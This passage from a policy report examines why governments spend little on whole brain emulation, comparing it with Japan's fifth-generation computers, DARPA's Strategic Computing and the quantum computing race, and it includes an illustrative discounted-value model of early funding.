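CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China invests in language models, as the United States does, but also pursues other routes to general AI, some explicitly brain-inspired. *Wuhan's AI Development*, also from CSET, describes the two countries as racing to build general AI and suggests that China might get there with better algorithms or a different kind of system. On this view, Americans who judge China's progress only by its chips and data could overlook its most important programme.

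China has good reasons to want an alternative to deep learning. The Washington Times (2025) cites the American chip controls as one, and another is energy use, since a human brain runs on about 25 watts. Some influential Chinese scientists also doubt the mainstream approach. According to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people exaggerate isolated successes in AI. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race*, a commentary from May 2026, went further, saying that the "brute-force era" of AI was hitting a wall. But in November 2026 METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests otherwise.

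However, emulation would be a poor answer to a shortage of chips. The Fudan team needed 14,000 processors to run a crude model at a hundredth of normal speed. Brain-inspired AI might save computing power, and most alternatives that Chinese scientists propose are either brain-inspired or even less like emulation. Zhu Songchun, for example, directs a state-backed institute in Beijing that aims to build software agents able to learn from little data. Hannas and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that computing-heavy machine learning attracted the most money and attention in China, as it did elsewhere.

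So China probably is keeping a second route open, mainly through brain-inspired AI. The government also funds some work that could lead to emulation, so at least one state has some interest in that goal, but it does not appear to be guarding the work from rivals. The Fudan team published in English, put its code online and promised to open the platform to scientists worldwide. The code for BAAIWorm is also public.

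## Fifth-generation and quantum computers: state races that began without a market

Governments have competed over two kinds of computer that had no customers at the start. One was the reasoning machine that Japan announced in 1981. The other is the quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. So the fact that nobody sells brain emulations is not enough to explain why states don't race to build them.

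### Japan's reasoning machines

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had named the earlier generations after their parts, such as vacuum tubes and transistors. The fifth was meant to reason, understand ordinary language and translate. *Introduction to the fifth generation* describes the project as one of several national projects, alongside others in supercomputing and robotics.

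The project began in 1982 and was planned to last ten years. Its machines would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Hanako is Taro's mother and Taro is Ken's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Hanako is Ken's grandmother. MITI's engineers aimed for 100 million to 1 billion such inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation. They planned to reach this speed by running many processors at once.

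MITI did not present the fifth-generation project as a race. Foreigners had accused Japan of living off other countries' ideas, and the ministry hoped to answer them with original research that it would share. It invited Britain to take part. The announcement caused alarm abroad mainly because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade.

### How Washington used the threat

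The American response came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces it to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and already wanted much more money for the field. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648–730 million over six years, on the grounds that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

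Kahn's superior, Robert Cooper, privately thought the Japanese were behind and had chosen the wrong technical path, but he found the threat useful in Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan, and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million the agency had requested for the first year. Congress approved the programme that December.

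Industry demand had little to do with it. Cooper and Kahn toured the country and found companies unenthusiastic. Roland and Shiman doubt that industry was as inactive as Cooper remembered, since chip and computer companies were then setting up joint research ventures of their own. They suggest companies wanted results within three to five years and disliked government red tape.

DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the funding by pointing to military problems. One example is a radar that tracked approaching aircraft automatically. Enemy pilots learned to arrive in groups of four and then scatter, and the radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it lost all four. Programmers back home needed several days to correct it. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such surprises, and chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter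 pilots, and a system to help plan battles for an aircraft carrier group.

DARPA also set dated targets, such as advancing speech recognition from 100 words to continuous speech with a 10,000-word vocabulary. The agency budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years.

The military uses were partly a way to win funding. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see where it led, but Cooper insisted on applications and dates because Congress would not pay for a vague "technology base". A determined official can therefore propose a military use for a technology that doesn't yet exist. Markram faced a similar problem in Europe and proposed treatments for brain disease instead, which gave other countries' defence ministries less reason to react.

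### Britain, Europe and the results

Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, wrote openly that the British government had set up a committee in response to the Japanese programme. John Alvey, a British Telecom executive, chaired the committee, which reported in October 1982 and gave its name to the Alvey programme. The European Community started its ESPRIT programme in 1984. Japan was only part of the reason for ESPRIT, because European officials had begun bringing the region's large electronics companies together before the 1981 conference, and they were also worried about IBM.

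*Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), a Canadian government publication, compared the four programmes and found that all concentrated on chip design, new computer architectures, software engineering and AI. It concluded that any worthwhile programme had to do the same.

| Programme | Money | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | About ¥54 billion (over $400 million) | Main project finished in 1992; MITI gave the software away |
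| Strategic Computing, United States | $1 billion, 1983–93 | DARPA turned to high-speed computing |
| Alvey, Britain | £350 million | Funding shrank from 1988 |
| ESPRIT, European Community | About 1.5 billion ecus in its first phase, half from industry | Continued in later phases until 1998 |

The British government provided £200 million of the Alvey money and industry the other £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). The programme faced cuts from 1988, and other initiatives replaced it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

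None of the programmes produced a machine that could reason like a person. The Japanese built working computers with hundreds of processors, but ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised machines. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven judges that the main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. In Europe, companies and universities had hardly worked together before the programmes.

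Strategic Computing missed its main goal but gave the military some systems it could use. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though Carnegie Mellon University continued research on vehicles. The navy got two useful planning systems, and speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. The most valuable product may have been DART, a program for planning military transport. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing.

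Japan's fifth-generation plan started a contest in spending between states, but a milder one than today's competition over AI. Officials in other countries named Japan and spent money because of what it had announced, but there is little sign that governments tried to withhold anything from the Japanese project. American officials came closest in 1987, when they opposed Fujitsu's purchase of the American chip-maker Fairchild, but that dispute was about chip-making in general.

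### What Shor's algorithm would do

People knew of a military use for quantum computers long before anyone could build a useful one. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's communication.

One common encryption system, RSA, relies on a number N that is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone may know N, but reading the messages requires the two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no ordinary computer using known methods can find them from an N of 617 digits, a standard size.

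Shor's algorithm turns this into a search for a repeating pattern. For N = 15, it might start with the number 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the pattern repeats, so its length, r, is 4. The algorithm then calculates 7^(r/2) − 1 and 7^(r/2) + 1, which are 48 and 50. The two primes are the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5. If the first choice of number doesn't work, another one usually will.

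For a real N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can prepare a combination of a vast number of powers and calculate all their remainders together. Reading the remainders directly would give only one of them, at random, so Shor added a step that cancels out most of the results that don't fit the pattern. The remaining results reveal r. A variant of the method breaks the other main family of public encryption.

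This gave governments reason to care about a machine that might be decades away. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them when the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how long a secret must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how long until somebody has the machine. If x + y is larger than z, it is already too late to protect some secrets. If secrets had to be kept for 25 years and changing systems took ten, an official in 1994 had reason to worry about a machine that would not exist until 2029. A distant arrival date might have made emulation easy to ignore, but it was much less reassuring for quantum computers.

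### The American and Chinese programmes

American defence and intelligence agencies began funding quantum computing in the mid-1990s. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which *The Washington Post* reported in 2014, showed that the National Security Agency was trying to build a code-breaking machine as part of a $79.7 million research programme. The agency did not appear to be ahead of civilian laboratories. In December 2018 Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, which authorised about $1.2 billion over five years.

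China at first focused more on protecting its own messages. In 2016 it launched Micius, a satellite that sends encryption keys using single particles of light, so that eavesdropping leaves a trace. The next year it opened a 2,000-kilometre cable link between Beijing and Shanghai. China also made quantum communication and computing one of its national megaprojects for 2030. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated Chinese public funding at about $15 billion, but the government publishes no total.

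American and Chinese scientists could see each other's progress. Google announced a 105-qubit chip in December 2024, and a team at the University of Science and Technology of China soon described one of the same size. The tests on which these chips beat ordinary computers had no practical use, but officials could compare the results.

The United States then began to withhold technology. In November 2021 the Commerce Department blacklisted eight Chinese organisations over quantum work with military uses, including breaking encryption. In September 2024 it required licences to export quantum computers. Whether a machine needs a licence depends on how many qubits it has and how often an operation on two of them goes wrong. A machine with 34 qubits needs one only if its error rate is no more than one in 10,000, while a machine with 2,000 needs one whatever its error rate. The rules also cover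 some of the refrigerators that quantum computers require. The United States introduced these controls when few quantum computers were on sale.

President Trump went further on 22 June 2026 with two executive orders. One calls for a "national effort" to build a useful quantum computer, and the other sets deadlines for new encryption, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*. Reuters' *Trump signs orders calling for powerful quantum computer, targeting 2028* (2026) describes them as part of a race with China.

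The Energy Department will lead work on the quantum computer, which has a target date of 2028. The machine is for scientific calculations, and the administration hopes it will be a stepping stone to later systems, according to PYMNTS's *White House Looks to Speed Up Transition to Quantum Computing* (2026). IANS's *US Launches New Push for Quantum Leadership* (2026) reports a $2 billion investment in the industry and a 2031 deadline for federal agencies to move to encryption that resists quantum computers. President Biden had set a goal of 2035 for that move.

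A code-breaking machine would have to be much larger than the chips of 2024. Qubits make frequent errors, so engineers need many of them to do the work of one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking standard RSA would take 20 million qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under 1 million in 2025. The gap was still enormous, but officials could see it narrowing as chips grew and estimates fell.

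### What stood in for revenue

| | Fifth Generation and the responses | Quantum computing | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's announced plan | Japan, 1981 | China and the United States | Europe, 2013 |
| Defined military use | Three, chosen by DARPA | Breaking encryption | None |
| Deadline | Ten-year plan; dated demonstrations | 2028 for a scientific machine, 2031 for new encryption | Markram's 2023 |
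| Measurable steps | Reasoning steps a second; words recognised | Qubits and error rates | Neurons mapped or simulated |
| Private money | A large computer industry | Billions from investors | Very little |

Brain emulation has had a rival's plan and a deadline, but these led only to talk of a brain race in 2013. It has lacked a military use that officials could explain in a sentence. Spies also have nothing to collect today that would become valuable once someone emulated a brain, so a government seems to lose nothing by waiting.

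Progress in emulation is also harder to interpret than progress in quantum computing. Qubit counts can mislead, but researchers can combine them with error rates to estimate roughly how far a machine is from breaking RSA. They can't make a similar estimate from neuron counts. The Fudan simulation already has as many neurons as a human brain but cannot learn anything. Until researchers know how much detail an emulation needs, they can't tell a government how close they are to building one.

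These comparisons have weaknesses. Japan's project was meant to build an industry, and DARPA promised "enormous new commercial markets" from its own. The reasoning machines had no buyers, but American politicians feared losing the existing market for ordinary computers. No country has an emulation industry to lose. Japan's case therefore shows that a government can respond to a rival before its product sells, but not that it would do so without a commercial interest at stake.

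Quantum computing is a better test, because intelligence agencies wanted quantum computers to read other countries' messages, whether or not anyone made a profit. Sales have remained small. IonQ, one of the best-known quantum companies, had revenue of $43 million in 2024. But by the time the United States started to restrict exports, investors had put billions into these companies, and it was already fighting with China over AI and chips. Some of the quantum controls may have resulted from that wider conflict.

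Even so, revenue does not seem to be necessary for a state race. The hope of future revenue is harder to rule out as a requirement, since it was present in both cases by the time governments were competing openly. The military case for quantum computers could also weaken if governments finish replacing their encryption before anyone builds a code-breaking machine. The machine would then be useful mainly for reading old messages and those of people who were slow to change.

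## Would a government gain by funding emulation early?

Governments may neglect emulation because they are short-sighted, or because funding it early would be a poor use of money. Intelligence agencies were not put off by the long wait for quantum computers, but they could collect encrypted messages in the meantime to decrypt later. Emulation gives them nothing similar to collect while they wait, so the case for funding it early depends mostly on the value of the finished product.

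### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses figures invented for this report. Suppose a government can fund deep learning or emulation for $1 billion a year. Each programme has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth $1,000 billion, after 15 years for deep learning and 40 for emulation. Deep learning also returns $0.8 billion a year from year 3, because the government can use unfinished systems, while emulation returns nothing before year 40.

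The discount rate, r, measures the government's impatience. At 5%, $1.05 billion next year is worth the same as $1 billion today. The net value of a programme is:

value = pV/(1 + r)^T − c × A(T) + b × [A(T) − A(2)]

where A(n) = [1 − (1 + r)^−n]/r

Here p is the chance of success, V the prize, T the number of years, c the yearly cost and b the yearly return. A(n) is the present value of $1 paid at the end of each year for n years.

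For emulation, the expected prize is 0.3 × 1,000, or $300 billion. At a 5% discount rate, a prize 40 years away is divided by 1.05^40, or 7.04, which leaves $42.6 billion. The discounted costs are A(40) = (1 − 1/7.04)/0.05, or $17.2 billion, so the programme gains about $25 billion. At 10%, the divisor is 45.3, the prize is worth $6.6 billion and the costs are $9.8 billion, so the programme loses about $3 billion.

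| Programme | Discount rate | Prize ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Yearly returns ($ billion) | Net value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 5% | 144.3 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 141 |
| Deep learning | 10% | 71.8 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 69 |
| Emulation | 5% | 42.6 | 17.2 | 0 | 25 |
| Emulation | 10% | 6.6 | 9.8 | 0 | −3 |

With these figures, emulation is worth funding at any discount rate below about 8.5%, so delay alone deters only a government more impatient than that. At 5%, it is worth funding even if the chance of success is only 13%. But if the prize were 100 years away, roughly the neuroscientists' median forecast, the programme would lose about $18 billion at the same rate.

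Intermediate products matter by more than the $5–7 billion that their yearly returns add to the value of deep learning, because those returns also help to protect the programme from cancellation. From year 3 the deep learning programme costs a net $0.2 billion a year, whereas ministers would have to defend the full $1 billion for emulation 40 times. A 5% chance each year that they cancel emulation would have the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5% to about 10.5%, which turns the $25 billion gain into a $4 billion loss. That risk is realistic, since the BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by more than half in two years. Even a patient government therefore has good reason to discount future returns more heavily if it expects its successors to be less patient.

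### The value of waiting

A government can also start later. Microscopes and computers improve whether or not anyone is trying to emulate a brain, so a programme that starts in year 10 might still finish in year 40, the same year as one that starts now, and avoid ten years of costs. If waiting ten years delays emulation by the full ten years, however, the government loses by waiting.

Waiting can also provide information. Suppose that after ten years, research on worms and flies reveals whether emulation will work. If it won't, the government can avoid paying for the remaining 30 years.

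| Choice | Net value at 5% ($ billion) | Net value at 10% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 25 | −3 |
| Start in year 10, prize in year 50 | 16 | −1 |
| Start in year 10, prize still in year 40 | 33 | 3 |
| As above, but start only if research shows it will work | 40 | 6 |

If the prize still arrives in year 40, waiting turns the impatient government's loss into a gain and is also better for the patient one. At a 5% discount rate, waiting saves the patient government $7.7 billion in costs, while the expected prize is worth $42.6 billion. It should therefore wait unless it sees more than about an 18% chance (7.7 divided by 42.6) that a rival would win the prize because of the delay. That chance looks small while no rival has started, so each government can reasonably wait because the others are waiting. This is not very stable, since one credible programme abroad could make waiting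 too risky for the rest.

Waiting has already saved money in brain mapping. A government that had committed to a map of a mouse brain in 2023 would have had to pay at least $7 billion, and three years later Schons put the price at $100 million. But the price fell because a non-profit, a technology company and academic laboratories developed better methods, work that would not get done if everyone waited.

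A small programme could avoid the problem. At $100 million a year for ten years, research on small animals would cost about $0.8 billion in today's money, far less than the $7 billion or so that the information is worth to the patient government. Zanichelli and colleagues also want to start with small animals, and expect successful emulations to guide and justify spending on mammals. Ten years may not be enough, given that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. Even so, the figures support modest research now more than either a crash programme or complete neglect.

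### If AI comes first

The benefit of emulation may also shrink before anyone achieves it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that human-level AI will arrive before emulation and then speed it up, though three steps would still cause some delay.

| Step after advanced AI arrives | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
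| Working out the rules neurons follow | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks |

These steps must happen largely in order and take 7 to 20 months in total, so the memo predicts a gap of at least about a year. A government that paid for emulation today would mostly be buying work that AI could soon do faster. The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about a week.

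That estimate depends on guesses about how much of the early work would still be useful, so the reasons behind it are more persuasive than the number. A tiny field cannot quickly put a large sum to use, and a brain map made today may leave out molecules that turn out to matter. The research most worth funding is on the rules by which neurons change over days and weeks, and hardly anyone is working on it.

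A finished emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo estimates that it would need 10,000–40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips, the middle estimate, would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation might think up to five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost $8,000–40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

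The memo's estimate of 20,000 chips matches Schons's, partly by coincidence. Schons assumed the simplest neurons. The memo assumes more realistic ones, but reduces the computing power needed by updating a connection only when a signal arrives, and reduces the memory needed by deleting weak connections. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletions. Without the deletions, the estimate is about 40,000 chips.

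Today's prices matter less if emulation is decades away. At the rates of improvement that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in 2008, computing would become 200 times cheaper in about 9 to 15 years. Sandberg later suggested that emulations would start to compete economically with people when the hardware for one cost about $1 million. Electricity could still be a problem, because in most runs of Sandberg's model the first emulation used far more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production. Cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, so emulations might never catch up with it.

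The memo's central assumption, that AI comes first, is common. According to the memo, everyone who has thought about the question seems to believe it. It is less certain that AI will then speed up brain research enough. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains and to make better models of neural circuits possible, but Schons is more doubtful.

The argument also depends on AI development continuing. If governments agreed to halt it for several years, emulation might be the best remaining route to a machine with human abilities. The memo multiplies two guesses of 10% to get a 1% chance of a world in which emulations are useful and such a halt is possible. But the memo evaluates emulation as a way to reduce the danger from AI, not as a way to give one country an advantage, so a government might value it differently. A state might pay 40 times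 the normal rate for a weapons designer whose knowledge nobody else has, but the first emulations would probably lack any particular person's expertise.

In the illustrative calculation, the patient government would break even with a prize worth about $400 billion instead of $1,000 billion. A 60% chance that AI makes emulation worthless would therefore wipe out the gain. An official who takes current AI forecasts seriously could easily believe the chance is that high. Nobody could have been so confident in 2013, when the Human Brain Project began, so this argument explains the neglect of emulation in the 2020s better than in the 2010s.

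### How little governments spend now

The memo's estimate of worldwide spending on basic neuroscience, about $0.5 billion a year, is almost certainly too low. The BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023. According to a footnote, the estimate comes from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which gives no citation for it. The memo's own appendix uses $1–2 billion for just the parts of neuroscience closest to computing.

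Its estimate for emulation itself, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, is more believable. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people work on emulation, and 500 people at $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year. The American BRAIN CONNECTS programme spends an average of $30 million a year on mapping methods that emulation would need, so the total depends on whether that work is counted. Even if it is, a programme costing $1 billion a year would be at least nine times the size of the present field. Much of its early budget would go on training people and building laboratories.

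### Whether brain research would help AI first

Emulation research might help a rival's AI developers before it produces an emulation. Bostrom raised this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a profile of whole brain emulation by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Scanning and modelling brains could teach researchers how brains learn, and other developers could use those lessons to build brain-inspired AI. Bostrom thought this would be less safe than other kinds of AI. A machine that borrowed only the brain's methods of learning might lack the human motives that an emulation might inherit.

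*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later essay on LessWrong, develops the argument by claiming that progress will probably come in pieces, such as an accurate model of one type of neuron or an emulated mouse. Any piece that captures something powerful about the brain would also be useful to AI companies. They could enlarge the cortex of an emulated mouse and train the result like any other network, long before anyone had emulated a person. The essay concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful, even though solving all of it would be very good.

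The essay adds that researchers will be tempted to use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because it would not learn the way humans do.

If this is right, emulation research has an intermediate product that governments want and that could start a race. So far there is little evidence of such a product. US intelligence agencies paid for a map of mouse cortex in the hope of better AI, but it has not led to a widely used learning method. The Chinese robot arm that ran on part of a worm's nervous system is closer to what the essay describes, since its makers trained ordinary networks around a partial brain. But the arm was used for only one task, and the worm's real wiring may not have mattered.

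*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI by only about a day. An appendix, which the AI model Claude helped to write, sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Thirteen had no connection to it and five had a weak one. The two with a strong connection, the idea of a neural network and a design for recognising images, both date from before 1990. Past influence is an imperfect guide, because nobody has yet had a complete and accurate model of a mammal's cortex to learn from. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene also doubted that the research would help AI much. Carboncopies suggests this may be because copying a brain need not depend on understanding its algorithms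 better.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that connectomics differs from other brain research. He divides the brain into parts that learn, chiefly the cortex, and parts that supply innate drives, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned. It is like a file of a trained network's weights, which reveals little about how the training worked. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map of them would be much more informative. It might help explain why people feel compassion, which could be useful to anyone trying to give an AI similar motives.

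The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The harmfulness essay partly accepts that connectomics may be an exception, and mainly opposes projects that aim for a complete emulation. Byrnes thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could also build a brain-like AI, and that somebody would probably do that before emulating a brain. If he is right, a government that funded the whole route to emulation would probably get a new kind of AI on the way, and so might its rivals if the work were public. No programme described so far seems to have held back for this reason, and the largest ones published their data.

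### Competition and the danger of arriving late

A choice that is sensible for one government may be bad for all of them together. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg's model supports this conclusion, since a late breakthrough could bring many emulations at once.

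The stock of chips shows how quickly this could happen. Using a forecast from *AI 2027*, the LessWrong memo puts the world's supply of AI chips at the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 100 million two years later. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, that supply could run 900 emulations in 2025 and 5,000 in 2027, if used for nothing else. Each year a government waits saves it money but makes a sudden change more likely when emulation arrives.

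Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, though with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, so that many different people could be emulated from the start. Their analysis of competition depends on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation is comparatively safe, and they tentatively recommended open research and open-source software. If thieves can easily take over those computers, emulation could destabilise relations between states, and openness might make matters worse.

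Open research and poor security both weaken a government's incentive to be first. If the results are published, the country that paid for them gets little lead over countries that read them. If security is poor, a rival could steal a finished emulation and skip 40 years of research, though it would still need thousands of processors to run it. The risk of theft cannot fully explain why governments neglect emulation, because they compete over AI models, which rivals could also steal.

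### Ethics and lobbying

Ethical limits on human research may also give governments reason to hold back. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team would need the brain of someone who had died or was willing to die. It would also need detailed recordings from living people, which require surgery that doctors could rarely justify without a medical reason. The emulation itself might also be able to suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of even emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals.

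These limits would slow work on a human emulation, and Schons lists the ethics of using human brain tissue among the field's constraints. They explain much less well why governments spend so little on emulating worms and flies, which raises few such objections. They also haven't kept governments out of human brain research. Europe paid for an atlas made from donated brains, and China has set industrial targets for brain implants. No government is publicly known to have planned a human emulation and then dropped it on ethical grounds. The limits would probably matter more if a government ever came close to building one.

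The lack of an expert lobby better explains why there is no small emulation programme. The head of Baidu asked Beijing for a national AI plan, and a former Google chairman led a commission on AI in Washington. Emulation has a few hundred researchers, many of them in academic laboratories. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the field's needs, lists lobbying governments for science investment among the activities that funding could support. It also proposes a study of emulation's economic impact and possible market size, the kind of evidence a finance ministry would want.

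A lobby would not be enough to start a race, though. Markram's group won a promise of €1 billion without an industry behind it, and 150 organisations have asked Congress to restore the BRAIN Initiative's budget, but neither effort made another government feel threatened. Lobbies also tend to form where an industry already makes money. Baidu's chief executive had influence partly because the company was already earning revenue from search and advertising, so emulation's lobby is probably weak in part because it has nothing to sell.
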